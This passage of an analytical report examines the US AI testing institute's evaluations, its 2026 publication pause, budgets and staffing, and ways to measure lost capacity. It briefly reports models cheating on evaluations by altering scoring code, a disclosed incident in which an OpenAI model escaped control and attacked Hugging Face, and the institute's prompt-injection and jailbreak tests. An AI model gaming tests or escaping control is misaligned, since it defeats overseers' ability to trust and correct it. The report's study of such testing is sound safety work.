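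The next evaluation came nearly five months later, and by then the institute had replaced much of its test suite. Five of the nine benchmarks it used on DeepSeek V4 Pro had not been in the Kimi K2 report. One was PortBench, a private test the institute built, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro performing as well as American models about two months old, but the institute found it was about eight months behind.

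The institute ran V4 Pro on rented processors and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own setup. The cost comparison was unfinished at publication. It left out PortBench because the institute's method could not yet handle partial scores, and one other benchmark because a test run had technical problems.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows most clearly how much work a full evaluation takes. Eight of its nine capability benchmarks were also in the V4 Pro report, and the scores for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched those from May, which suggests the institute reused the earlier scores. The new benchmark was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Carnegie Mellon researchers developed it, and the institute rebuilt it to run on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software.

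In its security tests, the institute tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model with four malicious tasks, hiding the attack in an email, a calendar event or a document. That makes 372 combinations per model, not counting separate runs in which an automated system searched for new attacks. To test the safeguards against hacking requests, the institute used 30 malicious requests and chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Other AI models graded the answers.

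The comparison also depended on American companies' cooperation. To measure the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and of GPT-5.5, the institute tested versions that lacked some of the public versions' safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with mixed results on safeguards.

The institute finished evaluating Kimi K3 much faster by testing less. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model and four days before Moonshot AI planned to make the model available for download. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests, partly because of how the model was hosted, and based the model's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

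They also tested K3's ability to attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so the test could have used up to a billion tokens. K3 scored well below the leading American models but above GLM-5.2. The report does not identify which institute ran which test.

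### More than 40 evaluations

NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, put the institute's total at more than 40 evaluations "to date", including some of advanced models that companies had not released.

By that day the institute had published five evaluation reports, including two from 2024. That would leave at least 35 evaluations unpublished, or at least 33 if the three DeepSeek models in the September 2025 report count separately. The minimum could also be higher than 35, because NIST was describing evaluations made possible by its agreements with developers, and it had announced none with DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

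NIST did not list the 40 evaluations or define what counts as one. An evaluation could be anything from a few automated benchmarks run on a new version of a model to weeks of attacks on an unreleased product. The total also includes tests going back to the institute's first in 2024, and NIST gave no yearly figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing sped up or slowed down after the 2025 losses.

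Still, the number is consistent with other reports that the institute kept testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that many had expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but that it had continued its evaluations. The institute shares results with American companies in confidence under its agreements with them, which explains the secrecy, but it can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish whatever it finds.

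### Research on cheating

The institute's best-known methods research of this period dealt with cheating on its own tests. An agent that can run code or search the internet may find a way to score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. NIST noted that METR researchers had already seen models alter the code that scored them.

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published in December 2025, described what the institute had learned from its own tests. According to CAISI, its staff had built a tool to search the transcripts of past evaluations for cheating. The transcripts already existed, so the research needed few new test runs, but staff had to build the tool and decide which behaviour counted as cheating. CAISI later published a follow-up post on its research blog. The blog also covered competitions in which participants attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

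DualChem, the first benchmark from the Scale agreement, came out on 28 October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 leading models on them, and the best answered roughly two-thirds correctly.

FedScoop reported that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that a Scale researcher worked with the institute. It is unclear how much of the work the institute's staff did. A Scale executive said the company had the capacity to build good tests and the government had expertise in the risks, which suggests that Scale did most of the building.

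### Guidance, standards and agreements

The institute published most of its guidance and standards work between January and March 2026, and it published no model evaluations in that period. NIST listed three documents by 27 March. AI 800-2, a draft, advises testers on how to run automated evaluations that others can check and repeat. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of test results, and AI 800-4 covers monitoring models after release. For AI 800-4, the institute held workshops with practitioners and reviewed existing research.

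In January 2026 the institute asked the public for advice on making AI agents secure, with a deadline of 9 March, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). It received about 400 submissions, or about 13 for each of its 30 staff, who also had other work.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans to help industry write standards for agents, support shared open-source rules for how agents connect with other software, and research agents' security and identity. The launch took little technical work, since the research and guidelines were still to come. A month later, NIST listed guidelines on agent security as forthcoming and was also planning guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers.

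The institute also signed several agreements, including one with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and one with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support tests of AI models that agencies might use. Neither agreement had produced a published evaluation by November 2026, though such agreements may lead to months of private work.

The 5 May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were more significant for testing because they provided for evaluations before release and allowed testing in classified settings. NIST said that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. NIST had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

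### The pause of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The institute was expected to keep testing models for the government and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

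The sources said the pause was to last while officials put into effect the executive order on voluntary pre-release reviews, which Trump had signed on 2 June. They said officials were also increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, did not explain the pause, telling the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

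The order itself is another clue, because it required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. If the institute had kept publishing hacking scores, it could have undercut that arrangement. There was also a dispute over who should do the work. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

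Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. Budd (2026) wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should have a role, but argued that open findings helped American researchers and companies, and that the institute had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models through its reports on DeepSeek. His office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

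### Two reports during the pause

The institute published two assessments in July. It completed the first, of GLM-5.2, on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The Chinese company Z.ai had released that model on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s story, so the whole evaluation took place after the reported order. The institute published the second, of Kimi K3, on 23 July.

The simplest explanation is that the pause allowed exceptions for Chinese models. The Action Plan had specifically called for published evaluations of them, and Budd had just made the political case for continuing. Someone could have approved the GLM-5.2 assessment in the nine days between its completion and its release. The institute could equally have spent those days on ordinary editing, since the report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

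If the pause exempted only Chinese models, it would have stopped almost nothing that the public was used to seeing, because the institute had published no report on an American model since 2024. It could still have blocked a planned report, such as one on a newly released American model. Officials may also have relaxed the pause after Budd's letter, or decided case by case.

The stated worry about cyberattacks does not fit well with the July reports. The GLM-5.2 report included hacking scores for Mythos Preview, one of the models whose misuse officials reportedly feared, and the K3 report gave more results for leading American models. If the aim was to keep such information from the public, officials did not apply the pause strictly.

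Nobody could have inferred the order from publication dates alone. The V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports came out 77 days apart. The gap between the Kimi K2 and V4 Pro reports was longer, at 140 days, though nobody had reported a pause then.

### Questions from Congress and the silence since July

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain why the institute had been blocked from publishing its assessments. Khanna (2026) also asked why the two directors and the web page on testing agreements had been removed. He wanted answers by 1 September.

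Khanna's main complaint was the narrower one that the institute had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had asked for them. He knew that the institute had not stopped publishing altogether in June, because he relied on the K3 assessment elsewhere in his letter. The June order cannot be the original cause of the omission, because the institute last published censorship results in December 2025, and its report on V4 Pro had already left the subject out on 1 May, more than five weeks before the *Journal*'s story.

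The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Budd had asked in June why the reports suddenly stopped, although the version of the AP story carried by ABC News said Congress began asking in August. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the institute.

By then 108 days had passed since the K3 assessment, with only an update to it on 12 August in between. That gap was shorter than the one the previous winter, so its length is weak evidence of a deliberate halt. The reported order is stronger evidence, but it came before the two July reports, and no public account explains what changed after them.

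During this pause in the institute's own reports, Scale published DualChem and the results for the 30 models, so the pause evidently did not prevent a partner from releasing joint work. On 24 November, NIST's page for the institute still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news.

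## How much evaluation work could the remaining staff and money support?

A budget of $10 million a year pays for roughly 20 to 30 people. A team of that size can run frequent small tests and a few full evaluations a year, but it cannot do everything the government has asked of the institute since June 2025. The most detailed estimate of the cost of all of that work is $84 million a year. That estimate comes from a think tank that wants the institute to grow, and some of its assumptions are doubtful.

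### What $10 million buys

The Institute for Progress (IFP) based its 2026 estimate on the cost of one technical employee. It multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 a year. IFP added 10% for other overhead, then added 10% of the resulting total for contracts and grants and 8% of that same total for computing.

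The full cost per person is therefore $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000. The headcounts in this table come from dividing several budgets by these two rates and are not IFP's own figures.

| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | People at $350,000 | People at $454,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Regular allocation | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million | IFP's figure for fiscal 2026 | 43 | 33 |
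| $20 million | House science committee's bill | 57 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" version | 74 | 57 |
| $27–28 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 77–80 | 59–62 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" version | 240 | 185 |

The last column is more realistic, because testers also need computing power and outside specialists. But its figure of 22 people is below unconfirmed estimates of the institute's current staff, which are about 30. The figure may be low partly because IFP used the top salary for everybody. IFP acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. NIST budgets about $144,000 for most of the institute's planned recruits. At that salary, with the same percentages, each person costs about $336,000, so $10 million pays for about 30 people.

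IFP's multiplier may also count some costs twice. It comes from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, so it probably already includes part of the overhead that the extra 10% is meant to cover.

IFP has published its full calculations in a spreadsheet, but the figures in its written appendix fall about $5 million short of $84 million. Staff for the four groups of tasks cost $52 million. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. With one for every six, plus overhead, contracts and computing, the total is about $79 million. The difference could be for managers, and it hardly affects the headcounts for a $10 million budget.

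For the administration's 2027 request, the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists an increase of $16.053 million and 34 new positions, or about $472,000 per position. That is within 4% of the figure from IFP's model, but the match is partly a coincidence, because NIST pays people less than the model assumes and spends more on equipment and outside research. Salaries alone take 43% of the money in IFP's model, while NIST planned to spend less than a third of its increase on salaries and benefits combined in the first year.

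IFP puts the institute's current funding at $15 million because it counts half of the Technology Modernization Fund award in fiscal 2025 and half in fiscal 2026, as Transformer does. If they are right, the institute could afford about 33 people at IFP's rates until the end of September 2026, and about 22 after that. Losing a third of its money could help explain why none of its teams was hiring at the end of that month.

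### From people to tests

The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since August 2024, though many may have been small. Without new money, NIST expects to publish only four reports in 2027.

Much of the work comes after a test has run. According to IFP, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, guessed the answer, or failed because the question was faulty. A small team can skip some of this and still produce a score, but the score will be less reliable.

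The cost of computing also limits how much testing a small budget can support. IFP's percentages would leave about $680,000 a year for computing out of $10 million. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network after an hour may succeed if the tester pays for a longer attempt.

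The simulated network attack used to test Kimi K3 had a limit of a billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, it would cost up to $5,000, which the institute could easily afford. But running five exercises of that size on 20 models could cost $500,000, most of the year's computing money. Free access from developers would reduce the bill for American models, but not for Chinese open-weight models that the institute has to run on rented processors.

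### The duties added since June 2025

In a June 2025 statement, Lutnick gave the institute six groups of duties. Besides the tests and foreign assessments, it was to serve as the industry's main point of contact in the government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and work on evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

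The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) came seven weeks later. NIST counts seventeen tasks for the institute in the plan, which matches the number of recommended actions that name it. One of those actions, on building and updating national security tests, appears twice, so there are sixteen different tasks. The institute leads only four of them.

| Institute's role | Tasks in the Action Plan |
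|---|---|
| Leads or hosts | Test advanced models for national security risks; look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI; test Chinese models for censorship and propaganda; hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year |
| Shares the work | Build and update national security tests; write guidelines for agencies' own evaluations; set standards for secure data centres; prepare industry for AI incidents; help AI companies resist theft and sabotage; gather intelligence on foreign AI projects; organise a hackathon; recruit leading researchers |
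| Supports another agency | Research on understanding and controlling AI; a centre for sharing information on threats; an intelligence community standard on AI assurance; government plans for responding to cyber incidents |

Many of these tasks are small, and a hackathon or a twice-yearly meeting does not need a permanent team. But other agencies can send different people to each meeting, while the institute may have to send the same few specialists to all of them. A biologist working on an interagency standard, for example, has less time for testing.

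The plan only recommends these actions, so the institute can legally postpone some of them. Congress did not increase the institute's funding after the plan came out.

Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), could add more urgent work. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not name the institute, and the agencies in charge of the reviews need only consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director.

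The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under the order may build on the institute's existing evaluations. Transformer reported that the institute would have a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards. The order provides no money, so the institute would have to do any such work within its existing budget.

A 30-day window matters for a small team because the team cannot spread its work over the year. The institute published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, 31 days after the model's release, so an evaluation of similar breadth could take up the whole window. If the institute has 30 people, its six teams average five people each. If two companies submitted models in the same month, the chemistry and biology team would have to split up, test less or ask for more time. Staff without security clearances also could not work on any classified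 part of the review.

### What $26 million or $84 million would pay for

IFP divided these duties into two scenarios. In the "limited" one, at $26 million a year, the institute would run its core tests on new American and foreign models. These tests would cover cyberattacks, backdoors, Chinese propaganda, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The institute would also write basic standards, do some research on foreign use of AI, hold the twice-yearly meetings and keep a small team working on international standards.

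IFP thinks a limited institute would have to give up several tasks in the Action Plan: joining the Pentagon's research agency in its work on controlling AI, running the hackathon, adding AI incidents to industry standards, and taking the initiative in protecting companies' AI secrets. It could contribute only a little to intelligence priorities and to the new threat-sharing centre.

The "equipped" version, at $84 million, would do all of this and also test models more often, with a larger set of tests. At $350,000 per person, IFP's staff costs work out to about 70 people for building evaluations and standards, 39 for running evaluations and following AI progress, 29 for sharing findings and working with industry, and 10 for bringing outside expertise into government. Support staff would be additional. The group running evaluations would alone be larger than the whole institute is thought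 to be today.

With $10 million to $15 million a year, the institute has tested American and Chinese models, found serious flaws in an OpenAI product and written guidance for other testers. That record makes it hard to accept IFP's description of the limited version, at $26 million, as the minimum that would still contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan. More plausibly, $26 million would let the institute do all of these things regularly, without dropping one to make time for another.

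IFP may have underestimated costs by assuming that most tests will last for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can build them and then move on to other work. The institute replaced much of its own test suite in the five months before its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If tests need replacing that often, the institute will keep needing engineers to do it.

IFP is not a neutral source. In the same paper, it urges Congress to increase the institute's appropriation and to create a foundation that could raise private money for it, and urges the administration to request about $84 million for 2028. IFP based its staffing figures on staff levels at similar bodies, including UK AISI, and on conversations with members of leading AI testing organisations, who are likely to see a need for more testing because it is their work. IFP also says its $84 million is on par with similar organisations,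 but this is weak support because IFP used such organisations to produce the figure.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a similar range for an enlarged institute, $67 million to $155 million a year. It adds $155 million to $275 million in set-up costs because its version would have its own high-security computing facilities. The federation also wants a larger institute, so its estimate is a weak independent check.

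### How much officials think is enough

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios told Representative Jay Obernolte that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He has not said how much it needs. The closest thing to an official estimate is the administration's request for $27 million, almost the same as IFP's limited version. The administration drew it up before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that raised official concern about cyberattacks in spring 2026.

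Obernolte told Kratsios at the same hearing that the institute would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", but gave no breakdown. As a reason for urgency, he cited an incident OpenAI had disclosed that week, in which one of its models escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's earlier amendment to provide $100 million.

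According to Transformer, the $20 million in Obernolte's own bill was a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which a House procedural rule prevented the bill's committee from exceeding. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what Congress thinks the institute needs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that $20 million would let the institute do much the same work as now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

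OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and backing, ABC News reported. A capable government tester could help OpenAI find flaws before release and could reassure customers.

### The British comparison

UK AISI has six to eight times the American institute's money, depending on the year and on how one counts the modernization award. DSIT, the British science ministry that runs it, lists £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, almost six times the $15 million that Transformer uses for the American institute. The current £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. British funding has fallen by 9%, but it is planned for four years, while the American institute depends on Congress for funding each year.

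The difference in staff is smaller. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the total at roughly 100, perhaps because it counted only technical staff. Transformer's ratio of more than three to one fits an American staff of about 30.

Britain therefore spends far more to support each tester. UK AISI's budget is nearly $800,000 per technical employee, compared with about $330,000 per employee of any kind at the American institute. UK AISI also has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares them with other users. Under IFP's model, the American institute would have only $680,000 a year left for computing.

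UK AISI's budget also covers work other than testing. The institute funds outside researchers and studies how to keep AI systems under human control, how they influence people and how society can prepare for them. These subjects mostly fall outside the American institute's current mission, so comparing total budgets exaggerates the gap in testing.

IFP makes the gap look even larger by calculating that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget on this as Britain does. That figure is a misleading target because testing a model for hacking skill costs about the same in either country, whatever the size of its government.

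The number of tests is harder to compare. NIST counts more than 40 evaluations, but for UK AISI, DIGIT reported only that the institute's review of AI trends drew on two years of testing. The Star reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American institute. The American institute may have found flaws that were not published, because it gives companies its results in confidence and they decide what to include. Still, UK AISI would be expected to find more, since it has three times the staff and far more computing power.

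### Could a small institute be enough?

A small institute could be enough if others did most of the testing. The government moved toward this in its June 2026 order, which gave the NSA a leading role in measuring AI models' hacking skills. The Energy and Homeland Security departments have experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and IFP expects the departments to help develop tests in those fields. IFP's staffing estimates include few people for measuring general abilities, because companies already do that well, and it thinks outside researchers can do much of the work on backdoors.

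The institute's joint work with Scale AI and UK AISI also lets 30 people do more than their budget suggests.

Other agencies could also pay the institute for evaluations or lend it staff. IFP thinks these measures would not be enough even for its limited version. Lent employees eventually return to their own agencies, and an agency that pays for a test will want its own questions answered first.

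The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a more permanent arrangement, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research centre to work alongside the institute. Outside organisations run such centres under long-term government agreements. These centres can usually hire more flexibly than an agency, which would help with the institute's recruitment problem, but the new centre would still need money from Congress or another part of the department.

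Company testing is a weaker substitute when the government needs to know whether a company's safeguards work. The company has a stake in the result, and the government needs people who can recognise a badly designed test. IFP argues for repeating some company tests for this reason. A small institute can repeat the tests behind a few important results, but it cannot check every claim about every new model.

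More staff would not solve every problem, since in at least one case the institute had enough people to test a model but no authority over what happened next. Transformer reported that the institute seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the model offline in June 2026, but that the results had little influence on the decision.

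## Can published output show how much capacity was lost?

Published output cannot show how much evaluation capacity the institute lost in 2025. The institute has released evaluation reports about 70% more often since February 2025 than before, but if each report is counted once for every major risk it covered, output fell by about 15%. Neither figure measures how many testers left. The reports show that the institute could still build difficult new tests and was not relying only on its work from 2024.

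### Little damage or a hidden decline

The institute kept testing and publishing after the losses, which may mean they did little damage. Another explanation is that it relied on tests and software it had built earlier, which hid a decline. Nobody seems to have argued either view in full.

Ted Budd, the Republican senator who objected to the publication pause, came closest to the optimistic view when he called NIST's experts a trusted resource for leading AI companies in a June 2026 letter. But he was arguing for the institute's right to publish and did not discuss the 2025 losses. Transformer reported in July that testing had continued as before. It judged that the institute had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence.

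The Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Federation of American Scientists come closest to the pessimistic view. Both argue that the government needs more resources for this work than it has, but that doesn't show that the institute's capacity shrank. IFP also assumes that tests can run for years once built. If so, an institute that lost the engineers who built its tests could keep publishing for a while, which could hide the decline.

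The two views predict different things about the work that followed.

| | If the losses did little damage | If earlier work hid a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reports keep appearing at a similar speed | Output holds up at first, then slows as old tests become too easy |
| Difficulty | Staff build hard new tests after February 2025 | Staff rerun old tests or borrow public ones |
| Range | Subjects change only when the mission does | Subjects disappear when specialists leave |

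The timing of the institute's publications doesn't fit a hidden decline well, because output should then have held up in 2025 and slowed in 2026. Instead, the institute published no test results for about eight months after January 2025 and then sped up. Its September 2025 report on DeepSeek's models came about 40 days after the newest model's release, and its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 came 31 days after release. The eight-month gap doesn't fit the optimistic view neatly either, although the institute was testing models privately at the time.

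The difficulty of the later work is better evidence, because it shows that the institute could still do more than rerun old tests. Its testers broke into ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, had built PortBench by May 2026, and then rebuilt ExploitBench to run on different software.

The range of subjects gives the pessimistic view some support. Both evaluations from 2024 covered biology, but none of the five later reports has biological weapons as a main subject. The institute may have lost biologists, or it may have kept its biology results private. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had been testing OpenAI's models for their abilities in biology and chemistry, and a year later the institute still listed a team for both. Priorities had also changed. The five focus areas that NIST presented in March 2026 included the adoption of American AI and competition with China, but not biological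 or chemical weapons.

The evidence therefore makes a severe hidden decline in capacity unlikely. A milder one is still possible, because the reports cannot show what the institute would have done with more staff.

### How a loss can leave the count unchanged

If five testers had left in the spring of 2025 (an invented number), a count of publications might not show the loss.

The tests those five people had built would still work, and their colleagues could run them on each new model, just as the institute reused most of its earlier benchmarks for GLM-5.2. The loss would show only when models outgrew the tests and the institute had to build new ones. Models seem to outgrow the institute's tests within months, so old tests could not have kept a large loss hidden until late 2026.

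The remaining staff could also do smaller evaluations. A count of reports would not show this, because the narrow assessment of Kimi K3 and the much broader one of DeepSeek's models each count as one. Even a careful reader would miss some shortcuts. IFP points out that testers have to experiment with the software around a model to find out what it can do at its best. An understaffed team might skip that step and publish a score that is too low.

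Most of the institute's work is private, so the number of public reports could have stayed the same even if the departures had halved the private testing.

The number of tests also depends on companies' consent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, which gave the institute more unreleased models to test without adding any staff. If a company withdrew, the number would fall even if no staff left.

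Guest researchers, other federal agencies and partners such as Scale AI may also do some of the work. Their help adds to the institute's capacity while it lasts, but a publication count cannot show how much of the work the institute's own staff did.

AI tools have probably made each tester more productive too. The institute already uses language models to grade answers. If better tools let each person do 50% more, a team that shrank from 15 people to 10 could produce as much as before. Without the departures, it could have produced 50% more.

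The hardest problem is that nobody knows how much the institute would have published without the losses. Before February 2025 it averaged 1.6 evaluation reports a year, and at that rate it would have published about three in the next 22 months. It published five, an apparent gain of two. But the institute had published only two reports before February 2025, both in the preceding three months. At that pace it would have published nearly 15 in the next 22 months, so five would be a shortfall of about ten. Neither projection is convincing, because the slower one includes months when the institute had hardly any staff and the faster one assumes that a new office could keep up its busiest quarter for almost two years.

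### Output before and after February 2025

The institute launched in November 2023, about 15 months before the end of January 2025. Another 22 months had passed by the end of November 2026. The institute's joint practice run on Llama is left out here because it mainly tested the participating institutes' methods.

The simplest comparison counts every evaluation report equally. To account for the range of risks each report covers, the table also gives it one point for each of the three risks that NIST names in the institute's mission: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The two early reports score two points each, for cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the five later ones score one each, for cybersecurity.

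| Way of counting | Total before | Total after | Per year before | Per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | +70% |
| Points for the three risks | 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | −15% |
| Points for the three risks, with DualChem | 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 3.3 | +2% |
| Reports covering biological risks | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | −100% |

Whether output rose or fell therefore depends on the weighting. The 15% fall disappears if DualChem is given a point for chemistry, although Scale AI published it and probably did most of the work. Scoring a wider list of risks would favour the later period, because the institute had by then started publishing results on agent hijacking and Chinese censorship.

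The totals are so small that the date of a single report can greatly alter the apparent change in the yearly rate. If the institutes had published their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in February 2025 instead of December 2024, the rate would seem to have quadrupled. The result also depends on how joint work is counted. Both early reports and the one on Kimi K3 were joint projects with UK AISI. If each of those three counts as half a report, the American institute's rate tripled.

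The news list on NIST's website has ten items from before February 2025 and eleven from the 15 months after that, so a count of the institute's announcements shows almost no change. But in that count, a research agreement with a nonprofit counts as much as the evaluation of o1, and the list omits the report on Kimi K2 Thinking.

The halt in publication is the clearest sign that the number of reports has little to do with staffing. The institute published three evaluation reports from May to July 2026, a rate of twelve a year, and none from August to November. It still had six teams at the end of September, and in November ABC News reported departures but nothing close to a total loss of staff. If the number of reports measured capacity, the institute would have lost all its testers over the summer.

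The institute continued to issue some guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Comments are due by 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Staff could have written much of the draft months earlier, so its date is weak evidence of how many people worked there in November.

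### What happened at two agricultural agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied a clearer case of lost capacity. In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved two agencies from Washington to Kansas City: the Economic Research Service (ERS), which studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which funds research. Many employees left.

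GAO found that ERS produced fewer key reports as it lost staff and that NIFA took longer to process grants. By the end of fiscal 2021, staff numbers and productivity had largely recovered at both agencies. But most employees were new and had less experience there than their predecessors, which a headcount alone would not show.

The fall in ERS's output varied by type of publication. Laura Dodson, an ERS economist and union officer, said the agency published 37 reports in 2018 and 11 in 2020, according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*. That is a 70% fall. Academic articles by ERS staff fell by 36%, from 100 to 64, while the agency's monthly reports on crop prices stayed fairly steady. GAO found that articles and research reports together fell by half between fiscal 2018 and 2020, according to Government Executive (2023).

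Routine work at ERS survived best, and a hidden decline at the AI institute would look the same. Difficult work also seems to have returned more slowly. James MacDonald, an expert on American agriculture, told HuffPost's *How Will Trump Sabotage Government?* that ERS had many publications again, but that many were "short, simple, easy things". He did not think its serious research was close to its earlier level. That is one expert's judgement, but it explains how an agency's publication count could recover before its research did.

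The AI institute's closest equivalent to the monthly price reports is running existing benchmarks on new models. Attacks like the one on ChatGPT Agent are more like the major research reports. Losing skilled staff would probably affect such attacks first, but the public learns about them mainly when a company chooses to describe them.

GAO could also judge lost capacity from publications more easily at the agricultural agencies, because the main purpose of ERS is to publish research and ERS had a long record for comparison. The AI institute had existed for only 15 months before the losses, and it does most of its testing in confidence.

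### What would measure capacity better

Five measures would show lost capacity better than a publication count. Most of the data is not public, but an auditor with full access could collect it.

| Measure | Already public | How to get the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents (FTEs) by role | Only a total for all of NIST's AI work | Audit or records request |
| Retention of named specialists | Career moves of a few senior people | Records request for names and job titles; audit for their actual work |
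| Days from model access to result | Days from release to report for some Chinese models | Audit; usually secret for unreleased American models |
| Share of major releases tested | The releases themselves and the total of more than 40 evaluations | Audit for the percentage; the list of models tested is partly secret |
| Computing spend | No separate figure for the institute | Audit or records request; details of classified tests are secret |

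The FTE figures would have to separate biologists from hacking specialists and testers from administrators, and record what work each person does. If the three senior officials in the transfer plan that Reuters reported stayed on NIST's payroll but worked on White House policy, an ordinary staff count would not show the loss.

Staff retention has a similar weakness as a measure of capacity. A staff list would have included Paul Christiano in September 2026, although he had recused himself from all model evaluations. The government usually releases civil servants' names and job titles on request, but a vague title such as "IT Specialist" might not show whether someone tests models.

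Speed should be measured from when the institute gets a working model, because a company may provide one weeks before release and a Chinese model may be hard to run at first. The size of the test also matters. The seven-day assessment of Kimi K3 would be the institute's best work if judged only by speed, but it was the narrowest of the five reports.

The share of major releases that the institute tested would show whether it was keeping up with the industry. Someone outside the institute should decide which releases count as major, because the institute could otherwise raise its percentage by leaving out models it hadn't tested. An auditor could publish the percentage without naming any unreleased model.

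Spending on computing matters because a test that uses little computing can underestimate what a model can do. But American developers may provide free access, so a low bill could mean either that the test was short or that the developer didn't charge for it. Recording the number and length of each model's attempts would help distinguish the two.

### Who could collect the figures

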